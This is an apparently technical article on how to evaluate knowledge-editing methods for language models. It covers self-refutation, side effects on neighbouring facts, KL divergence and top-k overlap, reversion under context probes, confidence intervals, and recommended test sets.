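These rates are per edit. An edit counts as self-refuting if any of its outputs refutes itself, whether the prompt was a direct question or one with both options, so the rate rises with the number of prompts. If each of eight answers had an independent 5% chance of self-refutation, about 34% of edits would count as self-refuting. AlphaEdit's rate of around 30% is therefore compatible with a model that contradicts itself only occasionally. Evaluators who want to know how often a user would see a contradiction should also report the rate per answer.

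Li and colleagues argue that self-refutation is a basic flaw of edits that insert a single fact. To show this, they forced unedited models to begin with "The answer is" and the new answer, then let them continue. Qwen2.5 refuted itself in 95.6% of cases. They treat the forced opening as an ideal edit, one that always produces the new answer and damages nothing, and cite the shortcut hypothesis of Liu and colleagues to justify the comparison.

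But the forced model's knowledge has not changed, and a model that starts with a falsehood *should* correct itself. The experiment shows what would happen if an edit affected only the first words of the answer. In the same model, AlphaEdit's rate of 30.8% is far below the forced run's, and so are the rates of all the other editors except WISE. This suggests that most of these editors' successful edits also affect what comes after the first words. The forced run is therefore more useful as a worst-case baseline than as a model of what editors do.

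Self-refutation also depends on which facts are edited. On a second set, whose new answers are real changes in the world, the rate in Llama-3.1 fell from 24.2% to 6.3% for MEMIT and from 29.4% to 5.4% for AlphaEdit. The unedited models could already give many of these answers, so the edits had less to change. In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit hardly improved (30.8% to 30.1%). Tests with counterfactual edits may therefore overstate how often updates to real facts lead to self-refutation, though not with every model.

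CODE trains the model on an invented news story that explains why the fact changed. Without the story, the self-refutation rate rises from 6.5% to 22.7% in Llama-3.1 and from 5.8% to 54.4% in Qwen2.5, so the explanation seems to account for much of CODE's low rate. A version without the first of CODE's two training stages had an even lower rate in Llama-3.1, 0.9%, but it stated only 10.9% of the single facts correctly.

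## Testing facts that should have stayed the same

An edit can also change facts it was not meant to change. The usual check is the neighbourhood score, which measures how often the old answer stays more probable than the new one for similar, unedited subjects. Because the score only records which answer is more probable, the correct answer for one of these subjects can lose most of its probability and still pass.

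Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unedited model completes "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" with "French" at a probability of 0.60 and "English" at 0.01. After the edit to Danielle Darrieux, "French" falls to 0.21 and "English" rises to 0.20. The prompt still passes because "French" is more probable than "English". But a model that samples its answers would now answer "English" one time in five instead of one in a hundred. "French" has also lost 0.20 to words that the score doesn't count. If any of those words now has a probability above 0.21, "French" is no longer the top prediction.

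The average gap between the two answers, which Meng and colleagues report beside the score, would catch this case, since for Blum it shrinks from 0.59 to 0.01. But it ignores all other words too. A measure that includes them is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the unedited model's predictions $P$ and the edited model's predictions $P'$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

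Here $w$ runs over every token the model could produce next. The divergence is 0 if the edit changed nothing, and it has no upper limit. For Blum, "French" contributes 0.63, "English" −0.03 and all other words, grouped together, −0.16, for a total of 0.44. The true value may be higher, because grouping the other words leaves out any shifts among them.

Each term is weighted by the *unedited* probability, so the measure mainly reflects drops in the probability of words that were likely before the edit. "English" became twenty times as probable but hardly affects the sum directly. To find out whether the new answer has spread to neighbours, an evaluator therefore needs to record its probability as well.

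### Putting the edited statement first

Ordinary neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so they may miss side effects that appear only when a prompt does. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Other words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", also became more likely. The researchers call such edits "loud facts".

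The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. One prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French, since the edit concerned only Darrieux.

The table gives the neighbourhood scores for single edits, in per cent, and the factor by which the KL divergence grew when the edited statement came first. Fine-tuning in the table refers to the constrained kind, limited to one layer. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

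| Model | Editor | Neighbour's prompt alone | Edited statement first | Growth in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 78 | 52 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 1.3 times |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 | 22 times |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 31 times |
| GPT-J | none | 83 | 63 | – |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 | 5 times |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 11 times |

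On the ordinary test, ROME and MEMIT seem to leave neighbouring facts almost unchanged. When the edited statement comes before the test prompt, both do worse than fine-tuning with this constraint. This doesn't make fine-tuning the better editor, because it often fails on rewordings of the edit prompt, and an edit that barely takes hold has little effect on neighbouring facts.

The KL divergences are only useful as ratios and can't be compared with those from other papers. The published value for ROME in GPT-J is 0.000018, which would mean that no answer's probability moved by more than about 0.3 percentage points on average. Yet in the same test, ROME turned an average lead of 11 percentage points for the right answer into a deficit of 12. The calculation may have averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing over them, in which case the true value would be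 about 0.9.

### Copying in an unedited model

The edited statement puts the word "English" into the prompt, and even an unedited model may repeat it. With the statement added, the unedited GPT-J's score falls from 83% to 63%. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the model gives the most weight to the most recent text in its prompt.

Later work supports the objection. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that context consistently shifts the scores of words in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, an effect called *contextual entrainment*. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences in 26 models. Sentences in the prompt became more probable even when they were false, though the effect was weaker in larger models.

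A low score on CounterFact+ can therefore count as evidence against an edit only if the evaluator has also run the unedited model on the same prompts. In GPT-J, adding the edited statement to the prompt lowers the unedited model's score by 20 points. The drop is 25 points after fine-tuning, 42 after MEMIT and 46 after ROME. Copying could explain all but about 5 points of the drop after fine-tuning, but it leaves about 22 points unexplained for MEMIT and 26 for ROME. In GPT-2 XL, the drop after ROME is 36 points larger than the unedited model's. The KL divergence needs no separate control because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt.

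Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated the test in GPT-J with 1,683 facts and got similar results. When the edited statement came first, the unedited model scored 62.0%, ROME 30.4%, MEMIT 30.6% and PMET 39.8%.

Subtracting the unedited model's loss assumes that both models are equally likely to copy from the prompt, but they may not be. The sentence about Darrieux contradicts the unedited model's own answer and agrees with the edited model's. An evaluator could test for copying by giving the edited model a sentence about someone else, such as "The mother tongue of George Orwell is English", before the question about Montesquieu. If the model answers "English" about as often as it does after the sentence about Darrieux, most of the effect is copying. If it answers "English" much less often, the edited subject is responsible.

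Another solution is to leave the new answer out of the prompt. Wang and colleagues did this by asking about other facts about the edited subject, which the standard scores don't test. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prompt is "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The scores below are the percentages of prompts for which the right answer is more probable than the edit's new answer.

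| Editor | Neighbours | Neighbours, edited statement first | Other facts about the edited subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 79.5 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| PMET | 81.5 | 39.8 | 27.7 |

On the prompts about other facts, models edited with ROME gave the new answer an average probability of 48.4%, against 3.3% for the right one. The model cannot have copied "New York" from a prompt that does not contain it, so this result is the table's clearest evidence that the edit did damage. It also fits the shortcut hypothesis better than the results on negated prompts do, because a city is not a plausible answer to a question about a colour.

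Wang and colleagues trace both failures to attention. After the edit, some heads in the middle and upper layers attend too strongly to the last token of the edited subject's name. When the researchers replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten neighbouring layers with those of the unedited model, the probability of the wrong answer fell by more than half in both tests. The edited matrix was still in place, so much of the harm came from how later layers processed its output.

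### Three faults in the usual scores

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* criticises the scores themselves on both CounterFact and zsRE. In the paper's test, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 preservation questions from each dataset, and a judge model compared those answers with the recorded ones.

*The scores rely on fixed answers.* The model's answer agreed with the dataset on only 33% of the zsRE questions and 51% of the CounterFact prompts. For the rest, checking whether an edit preserved the recorded answer tests for knowledge the model may never have had. Even a correct answer can fail if it is worded differently, such as "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the zsRE questions that the unedited model answered correctly, only 0.5% of its answers matched the recorded text exactly.

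*A model can score well by continuing text fluently.* As with Röntgen's name, a model given the start of an answer can often finish it whatever the question was. On zsRE, the unedited model's token match under teacher forcing was 40.6% when it knew the answer and 37.6% when it didn't. Because this score depends so little on what the model knows, it can't show whether an edit has damaged that knowledge.

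*The scores reduce gradual changes to a pass or a fail.* Pairwise comparison misses large shifts like the one for Léon Blum, while exact matching counts harmless changes of wording as failures. On CounterFact, the unedited model passed the pairwise test for 81.2% of the facts where its own answer differed from the dataset's. Some of those passes may reflect partial knowledge, but the test is clearly very easy to pass.

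The paper tests whether the scores respond to real differences in preservation by making 2,000 edits in a single batch with MEMIT and varying $\lambda$, the weight that the editor gives to preserving other knowledge. The usual value is 15,000. A lower value lets the edit change more of what the matrix returns for the keys of preserved knowledge. "Same top token" is the percentage of prompts on which the edited and unedited models make the same top prediction.

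| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: neighbourhood score | KL | Same top token | zsRE: token match | KL | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
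| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

At the usual setting, the neighbourhood score is only 1.6 points lower than the unedited model's, but the top prediction has changed on 23% of the prompts. On zsRE, the token match is higher after editing, even though more than half of the top predictions have changed.

The paper describes the existing scores as only weakly related to $\lambda$, the strength of protection. This is true of exact matching on CounterFact and token matching on zsRE, but less true of the neighbourhood score. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, is 0.87 between the neighbourhood score and $\lambda$ in Llama3, 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 1.00 in Qwen2.5, so the score mostly puts the settings in the right order. In Llama3, however, all the settings score within 2.6 points of each other, so a small difference between two editors could reflect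 a large difference in damage. In Qwen2.5, the range is 17.3 points, which makes differences much easier to read.

### Comparing the edited model with its earlier self

The paper's authors propose to drop the recorded answers. The evaluator gives the same question to the model before and after the edit and compares the two sets of predictions for the next token, using the KL divergence and the *top-k overlap*:

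$$\text{Overlap}_k(q) = \frac{\lvert S_k(q) \cap S'_k(q)\rvert}{k}$$

$S_k(q)$ and $S'_k(q)$ are the $k$ most probable tokens after question $q$ in the unedited and edited models. If four of the five most probable tokens are the same, the overlap for $k = 5$ is 80%. The measure needs no teacher forcing and is easier to interpret than a KL divergence.

Checking whether the model's top prediction stays the same after an edit can separate editors that have similar older scores. In Llama3 on CounterFact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have neighbourhood scores of 87.7 and 87.2, but the top prediction stays the same on 76.8% of prompts with MEMIT and 71.2% with AlphaEdit. On zsRE, AlphaEdit has the better token match (45.3 against 43.3), but the top prediction stays the same on only 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

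The paper also ranks ten editors on both datasets. The two rankings agree closely when editors are scored by top prediction ($\tau$ = 0.97) but not at all when they are scored by the older measures (−0.09). The comparison is not quite fair, because the older score is a pairwise test on CounterFact and a token match on zsRE. The agreement by top prediction is also much weaker in GPT-2 XL, at 0.47.

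The experiment with $\lambda$ shows that the new measures are sensitive, but not that every change they detect is harmful. Allowing larger changes to the weights will almost inevitably produce larger changes in the output, some of which may only affect the form of the answer. At the usual setting, exact matches on zsRE rise from 0.2% to 5.2% after editing, probably because 2,000 edits with short answers train the model to answer without an introduction. A model that used to begin "Mike works at" and now begins with the employer's name has changed its top prediction without forgetting anything.

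The overlap can also be perfect when the answer has changed, for example if the model begins with "Mike" both before and after the edit but then names a different employer. The paper acknowledges that looking only at the next token leaves out the rest of the answer. An evaluator can use the overlap to find the questions where the predictions changed most, then read both models' full answers to them.

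As with GRACE's sequential edits, a high preservation score means little without the efficacy score. WISE kept the same top prediction on 97.7% of CounterFact prompts, but its efficacy was only 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model.

### Beyond a fixed list of neighbours

All these tests use questions that someone has written, and an edit may damage knowledge that none of them covers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to reach more of it with EVK-Bench, which changes the numbers a model receives instead of the words. A model turns each token into a vector, its *embedding*, before doing anything else. EVK-Bench adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, of the relation or of the whole prompt:

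$$\tilde{E} = E + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The matrix $E$ holds the original embeddings, and $\sigma$, set to 0.3 here, controls the strength of the noise. The benchmark makes three noisy versions of each of 2,000 CounterFact prompts. The noisy prompts have no right answer, so the score is the cosine similarity between the final hidden states of the unedited and edited models, multiplied by 100. A second score applies the same comparison to ordinary text prompts about related facts.

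The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B after 1,000 edits. EVK-Edit, the paper's own editor, extends AlphaEdit with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on noisy prompts.

| Editor | Neighbourhood score | Noisy prompts | Related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

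AlphaEdit scores 7 points higher than MEMIT on neighbours but no higher on noisy prompts, so it may protect the listed neighbours more than the surrounding knowledge. EVK-Edit's small lead on noisy prompts is weak evidence of better preservation because its training penalises the same kind of change that the test measures. Its higher neighbourhood score is stronger evidence because that test uses ordinary text.

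The paper treats scores below 90 as a sign that standard benchmarks overestimate these editors. But cosine similarity and the share of correct answers are different scales, and the results don't show what a similarity of 83 means for a user.

A more basic problem is that some of the changes EVK-Bench counts as damage may be correct. The noisy prompts are made by adding noise to the edit prompt, so a slightly noisy "Danielle Darrieux" may still represent Danielle Darrieux to the model. If it does, the edit should change the answer, just as it should for a rewording. When the noise affects only the relation, the edited subject is intact. Because EVK-Bench counts every changed answer on these prompts as damage, an edit that had no effect would score 100.

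An evaluator could reduce this problem by checking the unedited model's answer to each noisy prompt. If that model still answers "French", the prompt is probably still about Darrieux's language, and a change to "English" is legitimate. The evaluator could avoid most of the ambiguity by starting from the neighbours' prompts instead. For now, EVK-Bench is better suited to finding editors that cause unusually large changes than to identifying which facts they damaged.

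### Choosing what to test

An evaluator has to divide a limited number of questions among near neighbours, unrelated facts and general benchmarks. Jeong and colleagues used all three to measure preservation after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. Their locality score is the percentage of answer tokens on which the edited and unedited models make the same top prediction under teacher forcing. The test questions for this score are about neighbours on CounterFact and unrelated facts on zsRE. Their general score is the average of five benchmarks covering mathematics, broad knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation.

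| Editor | CounterFact: neighbours | General | zsRE: unrelated questions | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 62.1 | 100 | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8 | 25.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4 | 60.8 | 35.2 | 60.6 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9 | 41.9 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| KLOD | 44.8 | 60.8 | 86.5 | 61.4 |

After the zsRE edits, LocFT-BF scores the same as the unedited model on the general benchmarks, but only about half of its predictions on unrelated questions are unchanged. After the CounterFact edits, UltraEdit loses just over a point on the benchmarks, but almost all of its predictions for neighbours change. General benchmarks therefore miss even widespread changes to individual facts. They do detect a loss of skills, as when AlphaEdit's score falls from 62.1 to 25.5. Factual questions alone cannot distinguish such a loss from ordinary forgetting.

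Near neighbours are the most sensitive test of whether an edit has spread, because the model represents them much like the edited subject. They work best for testing a single edit, especially when the evaluator also puts the edited statement before the question and asks about other facts concerning the subject. They can't show whether the model has kept unrelated knowledge, such as chemistry, or general abilities, such as translation.

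Testing **unrelated facts** helps detect drift that builds up over many edits. One edit will probably leave almost all of them unchanged, so a perfect score after a single edit is weak evidence of precision. The table suggests that edits disrupt unrelated facts less than neighbours, but the two datasets also involve different edits, so the difference in questions doesn't fully explain the gap.

For one edit, an evaluator should ask mostly about the edited subject and its neighbours. After hundreds or thousands of edits, all three kinds of question are necessary. Either way, the evaluator should run the original and edited models on identical prompts. Good preservation doesn't show that the edit itself holds, because an editing method that changes little may also leave the old answer easy to elicit.

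## Comparing standard scores with probe results fairly

The same edits can have both an efficacy score of 98% and a reversion rate of 39%. In published work, though, the two numbers often come from different facts, scoring rules or amounts of text before the question, so the gap between them combines several effects. A fair comparison changes one thing at a time and also runs the same probes on unedited facts.

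### The procedure

1. **State the claim.** Before choosing any prompts, write down the model, the editor, the number of edits and the contexts in which the new answer should hold. "After one MEMIT edit, Llama-3-8B still answers English when the user has just mentioned French cinema" is specific enough to test. This step stops an evaluator from testing one claim and reporting another. For example, Li and colleagues describe naming both the old and the new answer as a highly adversarial way to prompt a model. Failures on such prompts count against a claim about the worst case, but much less against one about ordinary use.

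2. **Draw the facts before seeing any outcome.** Take a random sample and fix the probes, or at least the rule that generates them, before editing. Otherwise the sample may consist mostly of failures, as in CF-a, where every probe had already made some edited model revert. Anyone who needs to try out probes can do so on a separate set of facts.

3. **Check what the unedited model knows.** A model can't revert to an answer it never gave, and an edit deserves no credit for an answer the model already had. *SUIT* therefore keeps only the CounterFact facts for which the unedited model generates the recorded answer. The same filter isn't feasible on zsRE, because models rarely produce the answer in the dataset's wording, but there the model's own earlier answer can serve as the old one. The check has to cover every form of the question, because the unedited model may already be right in some of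 them. In the tests of Huang and colleagues, GRACE *lowered* the scores on every form other than the direct question.

4. **Run the plain and probe prompts on the edited model.** Use the same decoding, output length and grading for both, and record whether each output gives the new answer, the old answer or neither. Otherwise a change in scoring can look like an effect of the probe. Xie and colleagues measure efficacy with a pairwise comparison but OM with an exact match. OP, which is also pairwise, is the better partner for efficacy. For AlphaEdit on LLaMA3 with the encyclopedia prefix the two hardly differ (73.6% and 72.5%), so scoring doesn't explain that result.

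5. **Run the same probes on the unedited model, and matching probes on well-known facts that nobody edited.** Some models give way to any doubting user or ignore "not" in any sentence. Without this step, an evaluator would blame the edit for such habits. The unedited model's results also show how much the edit achieved: a reversion rate of 39% means one thing if the unedited model gives the old answer on 95% of the same probes, and another if it does so on 45%.

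6. **Add a neutral prefix of equal length.** Put an unrelated text in the same position as the probe's, to avoid blaming the probe's content for an effect that any text would have. It should fit the question about as well as the probe does. GPT-4o mini rated the CHED sentences of Park and colleagues at only 3.4 out of 5 for coherence, so a smoother neutral text would differ from them in more than its topic.

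7. **Report joint passes, intervals and general ability.** Separate averages hide whether the same edits pass every test, a bare percentage hides the sampling error, and without a test of general ability a ruined model can look like a well-edited one.

### What yielding to context shows

A model ought to change its answer when the prompt contains good evidence against it. If a user pastes in a news report that a broadcaster has moved its headquarters to Montreal, a model that keeps answering Toronto has not used the report, whether it learned "Toronto" from an edit or in its original training. So one can't conclude from a reversion rate alone that an edit is weak. The useful measure is how much more readily the model gives up edited facts than facts it learned in training, when the opposing text is equally strong. Slocum and colleagues likewise compared implanted facts with the model's genuine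 knowledge.

For the edit to Danielle Darrieux, the probe might be a paragraph about the French language. A matching control would put the same paragraph before "The mother tongue of George Orwell is", which the model learned in training to complete with "English". The control facts should resemble the edited ones in relation and answer length, and the model should know them well.

Comparing drops in score can mislead when models start from different scores, as in the results of Gu and colleagues. They argue that editing makes a model more sensitive to opposing text, because a passage supporting the old answer lowers the edited models' rate of choosing the new answer more than it lowers the unedited model's. The rate falls by 73.5 points for AlphaEdit's model and 19.7 for the unedited model. But the unedited model chose the new answer only a third of the time to begin with, so its rate could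 fall by at most about 33 points.

The better comparison is with how often the unedited model gives up its own answer after reading a passage that argues against it. AlphaEdit's edits give way more often than that, but by less than six points. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the passages against the unedited model's answers, while the unedited model wrote those against the edits, including the one that mistook an asteroid for an isotope. AlphaEdit's edits may therefore have given way to weaker passages.

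If edited facts yield more than unedited ones, the difference alone doesn't show why. One possible cause is that the model once learned another answer for the edited fact, which isn't true of an unedited fact such as Orwell's mother tongue. To test whether the old answer matters, the evaluator can use text that favours a third answer, such as Spanish, for both kinds of fact. If edited facts yield more than unedited ones only when the text favours the old answer, that answer is still competing with the new one. If they also yield more when the text favours Spanish, the edit is weaker than trained knowledge in general.

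Editing can also change how the model treats documents about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested facts about other subjects. Of 500 candidates, 174 counted as well known because the unedited model was confidently correct under three prompt templates. For a question $q$ and a document $c$, the measure is

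$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing one. A higher value means that the model leans further towards the competing answer. With documents that asserted this answer, the median rose by 1.69 after MEMIT, so the model followed them more readily. It fell by 8.47 after cautious fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices.

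With false documents, both methods also reduced the spread of $M$ across facts by more than a third, so the model's response depended less on the particular fact. Random weight changes that damaged general ability slightly more than MEMIT did reproduced most of MEMIT's shift in the median, but almost none of its loss of spread. In a harder test, every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after the cautious LoRA edits.

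An evaluator should therefore run the control probes on both the edited and unedited models. The edited model's results provide a baseline for the edited facts under the same conditions. Comparing that baseline with the unedited model's results shows whether editing has changed how the model responds to context in general. If editing has made the model more easily swayed by context and the evaluator tests only the edited model, the excess over the baseline will understate the harm.

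### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator draws 200 facts that the model knows and edits each one in a fresh copy. In 196 copies, the model gives the new answer to the edit prompt, so efficacy is 98%. The probe puts a paragraph about the old answer before the prompt. As a control, the evaluator also asks each copy about a well-known unedited fact, after a paragraph about a wrong answer to that question. The table counts how often the model gives the old answer for the edited facts, or that wrong answer for the unedited ones.

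| Text before the question | Edited facts (196) | Unedited facts (200) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral paragraph | 12 (6.1%) | 2 (1.0%) | 5.1 points |
| Probe | 76 (38.8%) | 30 (15.0%) | 23.8 points |

Under the probe, 38.8% of the successful edits revert, but 15.0% of the unedited facts also fail, so the excess is about 24 points. About 5 of those points also appear after a neutral paragraph, so the edits are slightly more fragile than unedited facts whatever precedes the question, and the other 19 depend on what the probe contains.

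The reversion rate of 38.8% rightly leaves out the four edits that never took hold, but a user who relies on all 200 also needs the *joint pass rate*, the share of all edits that pass both tests. Suppose that, under the probe, 106 of the other 196 edits give the new answer and 14 give neither the old answer nor the new one. The joint pass rate is then 106 out of 200, or 53%. Someone who saw only the efficacy score and the reversion rate would probably have guessed 60%.

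Edits that pass both tests have to be counted individually, because the averages don't determine how many there are. If 180 of the 200 edits also pass on a rewording, anywhere from 86 to 106 could pass both the rewording and the probe.

The sample also limits how precise these rates are. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent results, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

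It works better than the textbook "plus or minus" formula when a sample is small or a rate is close to 0 or 100%. Here it gives 32% to 46% for the edited facts and 11% to 21% for the unedited ones. Combining the two intervals puts the difference between the two rates at about 15 to 32 percentage points. The evaluator can be confident that edits yield more easily than trained facts, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

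If each fact has several probes, their results aren't independent, because a weak edit tends to fail on all of them. The evaluator should therefore compute the interval by resampling whole facts instead of single probes, as Anand does.

### Reanalysing the attack-probe results

Xie and colleagues report no intervals. Their most striking figure, AlphaEdit's reversion rate of 72.5% on LLaMA3 with the encyclopedia prefix, fits 66 of 91 probes, which gives a Wilson interval of 63% to 81%. The 91 probes seem to cover only 59 edits, so some edits must have more than one. (For the same prefix, the efficacy scores fit 65 edits in Qwen 7B and 199 in Qwen 14B. The three numbers add up to 323, so the dataset size given for this prefix appears to count edits and not probes.)

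If all the probes on one edit gave the same result, there would be at most 59 independent results, and the interval would widen to at least 60% to 82%. Either way, AlphaEdit reverts more often on this set than MEND, which reverted on 32 of 91 probes (an interval of 26% to 45%). AlphaEdit's lead of two probes over PMET is far too small to show a real difference.

A narrow interval would not correct for how the probes were selected. There is also no control with unedited facts, so we can't tell how much of the 72.5% is in excess of what unedited facts would show.

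On LLaMA3, the editors that best preserved neighbouring facts also tended to revert most. The table shows how consistent this pattern is, using Spearman's rank correlation between neighbourhood score and OM on CF-a, computed from the published results. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table covers seven editors for the first two models and six for Qwen 14B.

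| Prefix | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia summary | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Repeated old answer | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Question | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.09 |

The pattern is strong on LLaMA3, but it nearly vanishes on Qwen 7B with the summary and reverses with the question.

With only seven editors, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For the encyclopedia prefix, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.4 to 0.99 on LLaMA3 and −0.75 to 0.8 on Qwen 7B. These intervals overlap, so the results don't establish that the correlation differs between the two models.

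The editors aren't independent either, since several are closely related to ROME or MEMIT. If fine-tuning and MEND are excluded, because they damage neighbouring facts far more than the other editors do, the correlation with the summary falls to 0.72 on LLaMA3 and −0.20 on Qwen 7B. With only five editors left, neither value is distinguishable from zero. ZsRE-a can't resolve this, because five of the seven editors have identical neighbourhood scores there on LLaMA3 with the summary.

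Readers therefore can't tell from an editor's neighbourhood score whether its reversion rate is high or low. A correlation between the two measures across editors also doesn't show whether the edits that spare their neighbours are the ones that revert. Checking this requires both results for every edit.

### When the ranking depends on the test

Even without probes, the ranking of editors can change with the scoring rule. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, applied different scoring rules to the same edits in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They used 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and tested MEMIT, LoRA and two editors that do not change the weights. The *in-context* editor puts all the current edits in the prompt, and the *retriever* includes only the four closest to the question. The table shows the results for GPT-J on CounterFact with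 16 edits at a time, in per cent.

| Scoring rule | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context | Retriever | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer against old (pairwise) | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| Share of tokens predicted correctly | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 20.0 |

MEMIT comes first in the pairwise comparison, which is CounterFact's usual rule, and last when the score counts correct tokens. Pohl and colleagues write that it also comes last in generated text, but their results put LoRA lower in both models. The unedited model's 61.4% is high because the pooled score includes prompts about neighbours and other unedited facts, which a model passes when nothing has changed. Readers can't tell from the pooled score whether MEMIT leads because its edits are stronger or because it does less damage elsewhere.

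Searching generated text for the right answer can produce false matches. After an edit about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one output counted as correct because it said that he was *born* in Rome. Pohl and colleagues read 200 cases by hand and found that false matches became more common in longer outputs, especially beyond 30 tokens. These false matches probably explain why the retriever overtakes the in-context editor as outputs grow longer.

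A judge model can be worse than plain text matching. On the CounterFact cases, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human raters 95.5% of the time, plain text matching 91.7%, and the smaller Mistral-7B 64.7%.

The number of edits made at once also affects how editors compare. Pohl and colleagues tried batches of 1, 16, 64, 512 and 2,048. With small batches, the two prompt-based editors did better than MEMIT, most clearly on MQuAKE and RippleEdits, but MEMIT kept more of its performance as batches grew. On zsRE and CounterFact, the in-context editor's scores dropped sharply above 64 edits because the edits no longer fitted into the prompt. Testing only 16 edits at a time could therefore favour a different editor than testing 512.

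The rankings may not carry over to newer systems, because these two models are small and old and the researchers tuned LoRA for batches of 16. Rankings also differ between newer models. For questions on other facts about the edited subject, Huang and colleagues rank LoRA second of seven editors in Llama2-7B and sixth in Mistral-7B. Across all seven editors, the rank correlation between the two models is only 0.21. A claim that one editor is better than another should therefore name the model, scoring rule and batch size.

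### Measuring general ability

In Anand's experiments, three of five model-editor combinations fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, after 1,000 edits. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and the neighbourhood results looked normal. One of the three was AlphaEdit in Qwen2.5-7B, for which Anand estimated the knowledge to preserve from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. This may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection of that knowledge.

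One benchmark isn't enough to show that an edit hasn't damaged a model. The cautious LoRA edits left MMLU at exactly 62.75%, but perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 9.8 to 29.0. The unchanged MMLU score is also limited evidence, because all the reported scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions and a confidence interval of about 58% to 67%.

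The choice of benchmark also matters. Most of the general tasks that Pohl and colleagues tried showed no clear difference between editors. The two exceptions were LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, in which it picks the most sensible continuation of a text. When LoRA was used for batches of more than one edit, perplexity on LAMBADA reached the millions in GPT-J and the billions in GPT-2 XL.

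### Two test sets

The smaller set below is for deciding whether to use an editor, and the larger one is for a claim in a published paper.

| | Tight budget | Published claim |
|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 100 that the model knows | About 600, from at least two datasets |
| Unedited control facts | 100 | About 600 |
| Wordings | Edit prompt and one rewording | Several rewordings, some with another name for the subject |
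| Probes | The one closest to the intended use, with a neutral text | Context, doubt and changed form, each with its own control |
| Side effects | One neighbour, and one question to which the new answer is wrong | Both of these, plus unrelated facts |
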